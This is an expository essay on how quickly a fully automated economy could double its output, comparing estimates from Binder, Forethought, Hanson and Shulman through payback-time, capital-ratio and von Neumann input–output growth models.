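# How fast an automated industrial economy could double its output, and how trade with human economies changes the time

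## What a doubling time measures and why workers limit growth today

The doubling time of an economy is the time its output takes to double. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects world output to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At that pace, world output doubles in about 22 years. Several researchers have estimated the doubling time of an automated economy, meaning a set of industries in which robots and computers would do all the work, including making more robots, computers and factories. Their estimates are close to one year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, obtained roughly that figure from US industrial statistics, and Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reached it by a rougher method.

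Neither estimate assumes machines much better than today's, apart from the AI that would run them. Most of the gap between 22 years and one year exists because the number of available workers limits growth today.

A yearly doubling would have no precedent, though economies have sped up before. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson put the doubling time of world output at about 900 years in the farming era and about 15 years in the industrial era, a sixtyfold change. Going from 15 years to one would be a fifteenfold change. That is a reason not to dismiss a yearly doubling, but it is weak support, because there have been very few such transitions and the early data are rough.

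### Growth rates and doubling times

If output grows steadily and continuously at a rate g per year, then after t years it has reached e^(gt) times its starting level. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g.

Output doubles in 23 years at a growth rate of 3% a year (g = 0.03) and in about one year (0.99 years) at a rate of 0.7 a year.

An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year ends the year 101% larger, rather than 70%, because new capacity starts producing during the year and adds to the growth of the remaining months. An economy that was 70% larger at the end of each year would double in 1.3 years. At 3% the distinction hardly matters, since doubling takes 23.1 years if the rate is continuous and 23.4 if it is annual.

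Differences in the growth rate also compound into much larger differences in size. With continuous compounding, ten years at 3% a year would leave an economy 35% larger, while ten years at 70% a year would multiply it by about 1,100. An economy could not count on finding the materials and energy for that much growth without changing its methods, so a doubling time is best read as the pace of growth at a given stage, not as a forecast for a decade.

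Output here means physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, machines and buildings. Binder does not try to convert this output into GDP, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the wider consequences of advanced AI, also distinguishes industrial expansion from growth in GDP or share prices.

### Why more machines add little today

Capital means produced goods used in production, such as machines, buildings, power plants, robots and computers. An economy adds to its capital by investing part of its output, and the invested share is its savings rate. Any country could grow faster for a while by consuming less and building more factories, but it would soon run out of workers to staff them.

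Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers an economy that keeps adding machines while the number of workers and the level of technology stay the same. Eventually every worker is fully occupied with the existing machines, and another machine raises output by very little. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

In a standard formula, output Y depends on capital K and labour L according to Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where A is the level of technology and α is, in a competitive economy, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of automation, takes that share to be 33%. If α is one third and the workforce is fixed, doubling capital multiplies output by only 1.26, and doubling output takes eight times as much capital. If α is a quarter,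 the figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling output takes sixteen times as much capital.

These numbers are probably generous. The formula assumes that firms can substitute capital for labour fairly easily, and the evidence Trammell and Korinek cite suggests that substitution is at most that easy, and perhaps harder. In the extreme case, where every lorry needs its own driver, an extra lorry without an extra driver adds no output.

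Wear makes matters worse. In the Solow model, the usual textbook account of growth, which *Stochastic bifurcation in economic growth model driven by Lévy noise* (2026) takes as its starting point, the capital stock changes each year by the amount invested minus the amount that wears out:

yearly change in K = sY − dK,

where s is the savings rate and d the share of capital lost to depreciation each year. With a fixed workforce and unchanged technology, output rises more slowly than capital. Depreciation therefore catches up with investment, and growth stops once the ratio of capital to output reaches s/d. Suppose a country doubled its savings rate and kept it there for good. With α at one third, its output would climb over some decades to a level about 41% higher, and after that the extra saving would do no more than maintain the larger stock of machines.

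Lasting growth has to come from better technology or more workers. Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Until about 1880, populations grew as societies became richer, and the additional people produced more output and more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which ended this feedback. Even before then, the feedback was slow because raising and training a worker takes most of two decades.

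Binder sums up the problem as "you cannot manufacture new workers". He argues that this labour shortage is largely why rich countries save and invest so little, since people do not build factories they cannot staff. The United States, for example, consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the remainder goes to replacing worn-out capital.

### What changes when workers can be manufactured

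Suppose now that a robot, with a computer to control it, can do any job in production. Labour then becomes one more kind of capital. If the economy doubles its machines, its buildings and its robots together, every new machine has an operator and output doubles too, so long as land and raw materials do not run short. The simplest description of such an economy is

Y = aK,

where a is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, after subtracting the materials used up along the way. Trammell and Korinek gloss it as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Unlike in the earlier formula, the thousandth unit of capital adds as much as the first.

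Reinvestment follows the same rule as before. Investment is sY, which now equals saK, and depreciation is dK. Capital therefore grows by (sa − d)K a year, and since output is proportional to capital, both grow at the rate

g = sa − d.

Suppose an economy's capital produces its own value in output each year (a = 1). If the economy reinvests 80% of that output and loses 10% of its capital to wear each year, it grows at 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year and doubles in one year. The 10% figure is reasonable for a mixture of assets. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer technical account, gives depreciation rates of 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures, and a fast-growing economy would need roughly equal amounts of each.

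In the first month, 100 units of capital produce 8.3 units of output. The economy consumes 1.7 of these and turns 6.7 into new capital, while 0.8 units of the old capital wear out. It begins the second month with 105.8 units of capital, all of them producing. After twelve months it has about 197.

Other values give quite different results:

| Output per unit of capital (a) | Savings rate (s) | Depreciation (d) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
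|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 a year | 80% | 10% | 0.70 a year | 1.0 year |
| 1.0 a year | 40% | 10% | 0.30 a year | 2.3 years |
| 1.0 a year | 20% | 10% | 0.10 a year | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 a year | 80% | 10% | 0.30 a year | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 a year | 20% | 10% | 0 | never doubles |

Automation alone does not guarantee rapid growth. An automated economy that consumed four-fifths of its output, as the United States does now, would take about seven years to double even with a at 1, and with a at 0.5 it would not grow. The one-year estimates need both a high output per unit of capital, which is a matter of measurement, and a high savings rate, which depends on what the owners of the machines want.

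With a fixed workforce, a higher savings rate raises the level of output once, whereas in the Y = aK model it raises the growth rate for as long as saving stays higher. In *The Economics of War* (2026), which applies a model of this type to military budgets, spending that displaces investment therefore lowers long-run growth, while in a Solow model it would mainly lower the level of income.

### Payback time

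Payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce output equal to its own cost, is another way to think about a. For the economy's capital as a whole it is 1/a, or one year when a is 1. Forethought uses this reasoning when it says that a $1 billion factory producing $1 billion of value a year points to a doubling of capital in a year. The shortcut ignores the output that new capital produces before the year is over, which on its own would cut the doubling time to 0.69 years. It also ignores depreciation and consumption, which both lengthen the doubling time. In the worked example, these effects happen to cancel almost exactly.

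The payback time of a single machine can be a very misleading guide to how fast an automated economy could double. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. An automated economy would not necessarily double that fast, because the robot is worth that much only where it has a factory, electricity and materials, and these make up most of the cost of doubling an economy. Also, $30 an hour is the price of labour while labour is scarce, and a large supply of robots would end the scarcity.

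### The premise of full automation

All of this assumes that AI and robots can do every task in production, including building and repairing the machines themselves. Forethought describes machines in many factories that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set, so no individual robot has to be able to copy itself. But if one necessary task still required people, the number of people available to do it would eventually limit output, much as the workforce does today.

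Binder's main argument for the premise is that controlling a body is the same kind of problem as thinking. An AI able to do every job that people can do remotely would need spatial reasoning and real-time control, and with those it could operate machinery. Hardware seems to him to be the smaller problem. Remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so machines can already do skilled physical work under competent control, but that control still has to come from a person.

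The argument is plausible, but it is about what such an AI could do and doesn't show that anyone will build one soon. In August 2026 Binder judged that current systems were some way short of it, and mentioned that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. We also can't learn much from the current growth of robotics, because people still do most of the work of making robots. By Forethought's count, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

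Conventional forecasts differ so much mainly because they do not assume full automation. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, based on current adoption, with fewer than one person in ten using AI at work every day. That forecast assumes that AI helps workers rather than replacing them, so the workforce still limits growth. Davidson cites a survey of economists, all of whom thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the organisers had not asked them to consider advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what would happen under full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concludes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and he grants that this prediction may be correct. The one-year estimates describe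 how fast an automated economy would grow if there were one, without estimating how likely that is.

### Where trade comes in

The Y = aK model also assumes self-sufficiency, meaning that the economy makes every good it needs and imports nothing. Binder's calculation makes the same assumption, with exports set to zero. A real automated economy would develop alongside human economies, whose production still depends on human workers, and they could affect its doubling time in two ways.

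An automated economy that starts with almost no capital has almost no output to reinvest, however high its growth rate, so people working in existing factories would have to make its first robots and machine tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a relatively gradual start for this reason.

Once the automated economy is running, it could also trade with human economies. It could sell goods it makes cheaply and buy goods that would take a lot of capital to make itself. In effect, it would get more output from each unit of capital than if it made everything itself. How much this would shorten its doubling time depends on what human economies have to sell and how large they still are relative to an economy that doubles every year.

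## Estimates from a single ratio of output to capital

Without trade, the doubling time of an automated economy that reinvests most of its output depends mainly on *a*, the yearly output from one unit of capital. The quickest way to estimate *a* is to add up the value of all capital, including robots, steel mills and power stations, and divide yearly output by the total. Doubling times estimated this way range from about a month to a few years. They differ mostly because researchers count different things as capital and assume different amounts of technical progress alongside automation.

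### Hanson's growth models

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, modeled the world economy with one kind of capital, which includes people's skills as well as machines. The growth rate is then the share of capital that goes into making more capital, multiplied by the return on capital after depreciation. For 1995 he put the share at 34% and the return at 10% a year, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. To double every year with the same share, the economy would need a return of about 200% a year, roughly twenty times the 1995 figure.

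Hanson doubted that any single technology could raise the return so much. Investors fund the best projects first, so the market return depends on the worst project they still think worth funding. A technology has to improve almost every kind of capital to raise that return. Nearly free electricity generation, for instance, would have only a minor effect in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

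Full automation is a better candidate than most technologies because nearly everything takes labour to produce. Hanson made this argument in IEEE Spectrum, noting that wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out the consequences with the formula

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

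Here M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. L is labour, which can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71%, whereas in the Y = aK model it would double output. He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years.

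As long as intelligent machines cost more than people, output in this model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they become cheap enough to take over human jobs, the labour supply can grow as fast as investors buy computers. The growth rate becomes

g = (technology growth + (α + γ) × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − α − β − γ).

If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of 0.347 a year. Then g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 0.45 a year, and output doubles in 18 months.

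Almost all of that growth comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stayed constant, the formula would give 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, which is no faster than before automation. The table shows how much the result changes with this and other assumptions. The 27-month and six-month cases are Hanson's, and the two with different computer prices follow from his formula.

| Assumptions | Growth rate | Doubling time |
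|---|---|---|
| People do all the human jobs | 4.3% a year | 16 years |
| Machines do them, computer prices halve every 2 years | 45% a year | 18 months |
| Same, but prices halve every 4 years | 25% a year | 2.8 years |
| Same, but prices stay constant | 4.3% a year | 16 years |
| Prices halve every 2 years, human-only jobs keep a 5% share | 31% a year | 27 months |
| Prices halve every 2 years, α, β and γ a fifth larger, slower general progress | about 150% a year | under 6 months |

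The steady growth rate in Hanson's model depends on technical progress, so his 18-month doubling time does not measure how fast machines of a given quality could reproduce themselves. Its closeness to the one-year estimates is largely a coincidence. Hanson also assumed that capital takes no time to build and never wears out. Both assumptions would make growth look too fast in the Y = aK model, but in his model they change the level of output and not its steady growth rate.

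Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, but its results were extremely sensitive to the human share α. Reducing α from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. He preferred the version with fixed rates of progress as more conservative. Models like these are good evidence that automation could speed up growth a great deal, but they can't give a precise doubling time.

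Hanson gave a much shorter time in a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that the economy as a whole grows slowly only because the number of workers grows slowly. If machines replaced almost all workers, the Y = aK model would apply and output could plausibly double every month or so. The post gives no data on the factories.

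He had reached a similar figure in IEEE Spectrum by extrapolating from history. The transitions to farming and to industry each made growth between 60 and 250 times faster, and he concluded that another such transition would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives between three weeks and three months. In the same article, he wrote that the ability to manufacture workers quickly would by itself only double or quadruple the growth rate, giving a doubling time of roughly four to eight years. The rest of the acceleration would come from cheaper and better computers, as in his earlier model.

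One extrapolation of this sort has already proved too early. Hanson cited a projection from historical trends with a median estimate that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025.

### US manufacturing output and capital

Manufacturing statistics can be used to check the monthly figure. An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of 0.693 × 12 = 8.3 a year, so each dollar of its capital has to produce at least $8.30 of new capital a year. Forethought reports that in 2022 US manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value with $5.4 billion of physical capital, or 48 cents per dollar of capital. That is about a seventeenth of the $8.30 needed for monthly doubling.

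The billions should be trillions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts the value added by US manufacturing at $2.67 trillion in 2022 and $2.90 trillion in 2025. The size of the capital figure suggests that it has the same error. If so, the ratio of output to capital is unaffected.

A firm's value added is its sales minus the cost of the materials, energy and services it buys from other firms. A car plant can sell cars worth as much as its own equipment within months, but much of the cars' value comes from steel and parts that other plants made with other capital. This difference between sales and value added may explain part of the disagreement with Hanson.

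Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a payback time of 2.1 years, so Forethought concludes that the capital could double in about two years. (Its summary table inverts the formula, dividing value added by capital, which would give half a year. The calculation in the text is correct.) Like the earlier example of the $1 billion factory, the two-year figure leaves out what new capital produces before the two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or 1.4 years.

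Wear and consumption, by contrast, lengthen the doubling time. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, it rises to 1.8 years, and if the owners also consume a fifth of the output, it rises to 2.4. The raw ratio therefore supports a doubling time of roughly one and a half to two and a half years. Forethought reaches its estimate of "roughly 1 year or less" by adjusting this figure for things the ratio leaves out.

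Two of its adjustments lengthen the time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster costs more. Forethought considers this a small correction, because companies have built very ambitious factories in under a year, such as Tesla's plant in Shanghai. The ratio also ignores the cost of labour, which Forethought puts at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. An automated economy would have to build robots and computers to do that work, which would add to the capital it has to double.

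Forethought expects robots to cost less than the workers they replace, and it argues that running factories day and night would more than make up for the expense. That seems right for a plant that now runs a single shift. Steelworks and chip factories already run around the clock, so they would gain much less.

Forethought's most important adjustment, which shortens the doubling time, is to assume that very capable AI in charge of both robots and machinery would get two to four times as much output from the same capital. Its evidence is that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and that the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of about six, which Forethought considered too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

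This evidence is only loosely connected to the question. Some of the best firms are ahead because they own better equipment, and Forethought expects AI to improve equipment more slowly than planning. A firm can also produce a lot per worker without producing a lot per dollar of machinery. Without this assumption, the first method gives a doubling time of about two years.

The value of the capital is also uncertain. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report*, manufacturing corporations held $2.37 trillion of net property, plant and equipment at the end of 2025, less than half the amount Forethought uses for 2022. With that figure and value added for 2025, the payback time would be under ten months and the doubling time about seven months. But company accounts generally record a plant at its original price minus depreciation. Doubling the economy would require building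 new plants at current prices, so Forethought's figure is probably closer to the cost.

### The payback time of a robot

Forethought's other method starts from a single humanoid robot. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good control would make it twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. Forethought uses $100,000, so the robot would pay for itself in five months. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives the same price for today's models, of which manufacturers make perhaps 10,000 a year.

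Forethought then corrects this figure, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the number of robot factories would have to double too, and manufacturers would have to spread the whole cost of the new factories over one year's robots. The factory cost included in each robot's price would then be ten times higher.

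How much this matters depends on how large the charge was to begin with. Suppose that it makes up a share f of the $100,000 price, and that robots double in T years. Leaving compounding aside, what a robot produces in that time has to cover its full cost:

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + 10f/T).

T is one year if f is 16%, about a year and a half if f is 50%, and two years if factories account for the entire price. Forethought's corrected range of one to two years therefore holds for any f above about 16%.

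Forethought also points out that construction now takes one to two years and would have to be drastically faster for robots to double in five months. But AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the cost of a robot today. If their pay is half of that cost, the doubling time falls by half, and Forethought again estimates about one year or less. It gives this method less weight than the manufacturing ratio, which seems right because so many of the numbers are guesses.

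At the end of its appendix, Forethought more cautiously gives a tentative estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades" for the first robot doublings. It mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. But their manufacturers could buy steel, power and machine tools from an economy many times their size, which an automated economy trying to double everything at once couldn't do.

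### Shulman's estimate

The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects somewhat faster growth. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considered a $50,000 robot doing work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which would pay for itself within months. He also asked the broader question of how long computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce an equal quantity of themselves. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the robot's payback was a financial return, and Shulman agreed and said that the physical return would diverge from it.

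Shulman made the same correction as Forethought. Firms might use a factory for ten years and its equipment for five, but when the whole system has to double in one year, the capital cost of each robot rises about tenfold. Shulman thinks savings elsewhere could offset this increase. He expects far larger production volumes, better designs and the end of payments for human expertise to reduce costs by a combined factor of ten or more. On that basis, he estimates that the doubling time of robots would be less than a year, later falling to months.

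Shulman's figure depends on a tenfold fall in costs that has not happened yet. If costs fell only threefold, the extra capital charges would outweigh the savings. His estimate is better read as a forecast for an improving robot industry than as a measure of what existing factories could do.

He applied the same reasoning to computer chips in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024). An H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, cost around $30,000. If it could do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running nonstop.

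The factories that make such chips take much longer to earn back their cost. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Even if it had spent nothing on materials or wages, it would have needed 17 months of revenue to buy its factories again. To double its factories within a year, it would have to charge much more for its chips.

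Shulman answers that buyers could afford to pay ten times the price, because an H100 that kept earning $100 an hour would still earn back its cost in 3,000 hours, or about four months.

Energy was his other example. The best solar panels take less than a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, and some types in sunny deserts take about two-thirds of a year. Studies that estimate this time spread the energy used to build the panel factory over all the panels it will ever make. In a rapid expansion that energy has to be recovered early, so the real time would be longer. Shulman nevertheless thinks energy output could double in a month if solar technology improves about tenfold again, which would go well beyond current production methods.

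### Why payback in weeks does not mean doubling in weeks

The earlier case of the $30,000 robot showed that a machine can pay for itself much faster than an economy can double. Suppose, for example, that a $100,000 robot works with $500,000 worth of machine tools, buildings and power supply, and together they produce $300,000 of value a year after paying for materials. While workers are scarce, most of that value goes to whoever supplies the labour. If the robot earns $240,000 of it and the equipment $60,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.

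To expand production, though, the economy has to build another robot and another set of equipment, which together cost $600,000. At $300,000 of output a year, that takes two years, or 1.4 years with continuous reinvestment. Halving the price of the robot would halve its payback time but reduce the payback time of the robot and equipment together only from 2 years to 1.83. Even if robots were free, it would be 1.67 years.

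The robot's high earnings would also end once robots were plentiful. Robots would pay for themselves in five months and equipment in more than eight years, so investors would buy robots until there was too little equipment for them to work with. Rents for equipment would then rise, and the pay for a robot's work would fall. If robots and equipment wear out equally fast, this would continue until a dollar invested in either earned the same. In the example, the robot would then earn $50,000 a year and the equipment $250,000, and both would pay for themselves in two years. Together they would still produce $300,000 a year, so the economy's growth rate would not change.

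Hanson's model has the same feature. Investors add intelligent machines until a machine's earnings just cover the interest on its price and its loss of value as newer computers get cheaper. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

The same problem affects Shulman's chip. Ten million H100s, each earning $100 an hour all year, would take in almost $9 trillion, three times the value added by all of US manufacturing. Employers would not pay for that much extra professional work at the old rate. The early profits would still draw investment into chips and robots very quickly.

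A ratio for the whole manufacturing sector omits less capital than a ratio for a robot or chip alone, because it includes buildings and machinery. But it still omits the capital that supplies factories with ore, electricity and freight, which belongs to mining, power and transport companies. Suppose an economy had half its capital in manufacturing, producing 48 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, and half in supporting industries, producing only 20 cents. The average would be 34 cents. If the economy reinvested all its output continuously and its capital didn't wear out, it would double in 2.0 years, instead of the 1.4 years calculated from the manufacturing ratio alone.

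Much of what manufacturers now make, such as food and medicine, also can't be used to build factories, and the plants that make it can't simply switch to making machine tools. An estimate has to establish which industries an expanding economy needs and in what proportions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this with data on 398 US industries, and Binder still arrives at a doubling time of roughly a year.

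## Estimates from input–output tables

An input–output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder combined the US tables with figures for each industry's buildings and equipment, and used a theory by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy in which industries make goods out of one another's products. For example, mines need machines to dig ore, steelworks turn the ore into steel, and machine builders turn the steel into more machines, some of which go to the mines.

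Each way of producing something is a process. Running it for one period uses up fixed quantities of some goods and yields fixed quantities of others. Equipment is both an input and an output. For example, a process that starts with a new lathe ends with a slightly worn one, which counts as a different good.

Von Neumann assumed that doubling a process's inputs doubles its output, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. In his model, workers consume only necessities, which count as inputs, and the economy reinvests everything else. The assumption about labour was unrealistic in 1932 and still is. An automated economy would come much closer to meeting it, with electricity and spare parts for robots replacing workers' necessities as inputs. Its natural resources would still be limited.

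The scarcest good limits how fast an economy can grow. Suppose that over a year an economy uses up 100 tonnes of steel and makes 150, and uses up 100 machines and makes 120. It has enough steel to expand all production by 50% the next year, but only enough machines to expand it by 20%, so it can grow by 20%. It would grow faster if it moved some resources from steelmaking to machine building.

Von Neumann proved that improving the mix in this way leads to a maximum growth rate, which economists call the von Neumann rate. He also proved that it equals the interest rate at which the processes in use just break even and no process makes a profit. If the available processes use up more than they yield, the rate is negative and the economy shrinks whatever mix its managers choose.

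### A two-good example

The numbers in this example are invented. An automated economy produces only machinery and energy equipment, and each new unit of capacity requires one unit of each. In a year, a unit of capacity can make either 3 units of machinery or 1 unit of energy equipment. Nothing wears out, and the economy reinvests all its output.

The economy must divide its capacity between the two goods. The table shows what each unit of existing capacity would add in a year.

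| Share of capacity making machinery | Machinery made | Energy equipment made | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Growth is fastest when a quarter of capacity makes machinery, because the economy then produces the two goods in exactly the proportions it needs. The growth rate is

g = (3 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75 a year,

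and output doubles in 0.693 / 0.75 = 0.92 years. The payback time gives the same answer. One unit of capacity takes a third of a year to make the machinery for a copy of itself and a full year to make the energy equipment, or one and a third years in all, and 1 / 1.33 = 0.75.

The good that takes longest to make affects the result most. If capacity could make machinery twice as fast, g would rise only to 0.86, compared with 1.2 if it could make energy equipment twice as fast.

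The example also shows that a single ratio of output to capital can overstate growth. Suppose the economy divides its capacity evenly between the two goods, and each sells for $1. A unit of capacity then costs $2 and produces $2 worth of goods a year, which suggests a growth rate of 1.0. The true rate with this split is 0.5, because two-thirds of the machinery has no energy equipment to go with it, and no split can raise the rate above 0.75.

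At the right prices, the ratio does give the maximum growth rate. Energy equipment takes three times as much capacity to make as machinery, so if machinery costs $1, energy equipment should cost $3. A unit of capacity then costs $4 and produces $3 worth of either good a year. The return is 75%, which equals the maximum growth rate, as von Neumann's theorem requires.

### Leontief's tables

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to collect data on the inputs needed to make the thousands of goods in a real economy. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables of these inputs in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

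The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years about what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into input–output tables. The latest detailed tables are for 2017 and cover about 402 industries and commodities (BEA 2023). They give one mix of inputs for each industry, whereas von Neumann's model allowed a choice among many.

The growth calculation needs three tables of numbers, or matrices, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry:

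- A lists purchased inputs. Its entry for steel and cars is the value of the steel that carmakers use up per dollar of cars.
- B lists capital requirements. Its entry for machine tools and cars is the value of the machine tools that carmakers must own per dollar of yearly output. Okuyama, in *Dynamic input–output analysis*, calls such an entry a capital coefficient.
- D lists depreciation. Its entry for machine tools and cars is what carmakers must spend each year on replacing worn-out machine tools, again per dollar of output.

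In another example with invented numbers, a carmaker produces $100 million worth of cars a year. It uses $10 million of steel a year and owns $20 million of machine tools, a tenth of which wear out each year. Its entries are 0.10 in A, 0.20 in B and 0.02 in D. To grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, it needs $10 million of machine tools a year on top of the $2 million that replace worn ones.

Now let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes or exports anything, each good has three uses. Industries use some of it up as an input (Ax), some replaces worn-out capital (Dx), and the rest becomes new capital. When all industries grow at the same rate g, the new capital they need is gBx. Output has to equal the sum of the uses:

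x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Moving the first two uses to the left gives

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. On the left is what remains of each good after production has replaced everything it used up or wore out. On the right is what the economy must add to its capital to grow at rate g. Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, writes Leontief's version in the same way but without a separate matrix for depreciation.

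The equation does not include wages, because A, B and D list only goods and services that industries produce. It therefore describes an economy in which labour costs nothing.

With a single good, the equation reduces to g = (1 − A − D)/B. This is the Y = aK model with all output reinvested, where a = (1 − A)/B is the output per unit of capital and d = D/B is the depreciation rate.

The two-good example fits the equation too. Making one unit of machinery a year takes a third of a unit of capacity, and making one unit of energy equipment takes a whole unit. If the yearly outputs are x₁ and x₂, each good has to satisfy the same condition:

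x₁ = g(x₁/3 + x₂) and x₂ = g(x₁/3 + x₂).

The two outputs must therefore be equal, which leaves 1 = g × 4/3 and again gives g = 0.75.

### Why there is one rate and one mix

An equation with hundreds of unknowns might have many solutions. To see why only one of them matters, rewrite it as

Mx = (1/g)x, where M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B.

Each entry of M is the total amount of one good that the economy must produce to equip one industry for an extra dollar of yearly output, including indirect needs such as the steel in the machines that make the machine tools. None of these amounts can be negative. If every industry also depends directly or indirectly on every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem shows that there is exactly one mix of positive outputs that M multiplies by a constant. This constant is the largest eigenvalue of M, and g is 1 divided by it.

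The theorem also guarantees a set of prices at which every industry earns the same return, g, on its capital. At those prices, the yearly surplus of any mix of industries is worth g times its capital. No mix can sustain growth faster than g, because it would have to add more to its capital each year than its entire surplus.

Real industries do not all depend on one another; steelmaking, for example, does not require babysitting. Von Neumann, by contrast, assumed that every process uses or makes at least a little of every good. *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* (Szyld, 1985) shows that, without such an assumption, steady growth is possible if each industry depends on all the others for either materials or capital. If some industries do not, steady growth may still be possible, depending on how fast separate groups of industries could grow on their own. An economy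 growing at its maximum rate would not run industries whose output no producer needs.

The solution describes an economy that already has the right mix of capital. From an arbitrary starting point, the dynamic model's equations can lead to negative output in some industries, which is impossible. Okuyama lists this as one of the model's two main problems. How today's economy could reach the right mix must be calculated separately.

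### The data for the United States

For the matrix A, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 commodities in the 2017 tables that share a name with an industry. For B, it combines BEA figures for the value of equipment and structures in each of about 70 broad industries with a BEA breakdown of each industry's capital into roughly 60 types, such as trucks, computers and warehouses. Binder matched each type to the industry that makes it. If an industry owned $1.50 of capital per dollar of yearly output and a fifth of that capital was trucks, its entry for trucks would be 0.30.

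Firms also depend on capital that belongs to governments. Binder added $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power utilities, and divided them among the industries that use them. This raised the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The entries of D depend on the type of asset as well as its value, so a single average rate would hide differences between industries. Power companies own mostly long-lived structures and lose about 3% of their capital a year, while electronics manufacturers own short-lived equipment and lose more than 15%.

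With labour free and plants running as they did when the Census Bureau surveyed them, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years. But many plants run only one or two shifts, so the same capital could produce more. Binder considers three higher levels of utilisation:

- At full production, plants keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- Emergency utilisation is what plants could sustain in a national emergency, with staff around the clock and realistic pauses for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
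- At 168 hours a week, every plant runs all the time, which is a theoretical limit.

Higher utilisation reduces the capital needed per dollar of output, so the calculation divides the capital entries by the factor by which output rises. The entries for materials stay the same, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs. Free-labour growth rises to 0.77 a year at full production, 0.85 at emergency utilisation and 1.38 at 168 hours a week. These figures assume that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower and the 168-hour rate about 9 points lower.

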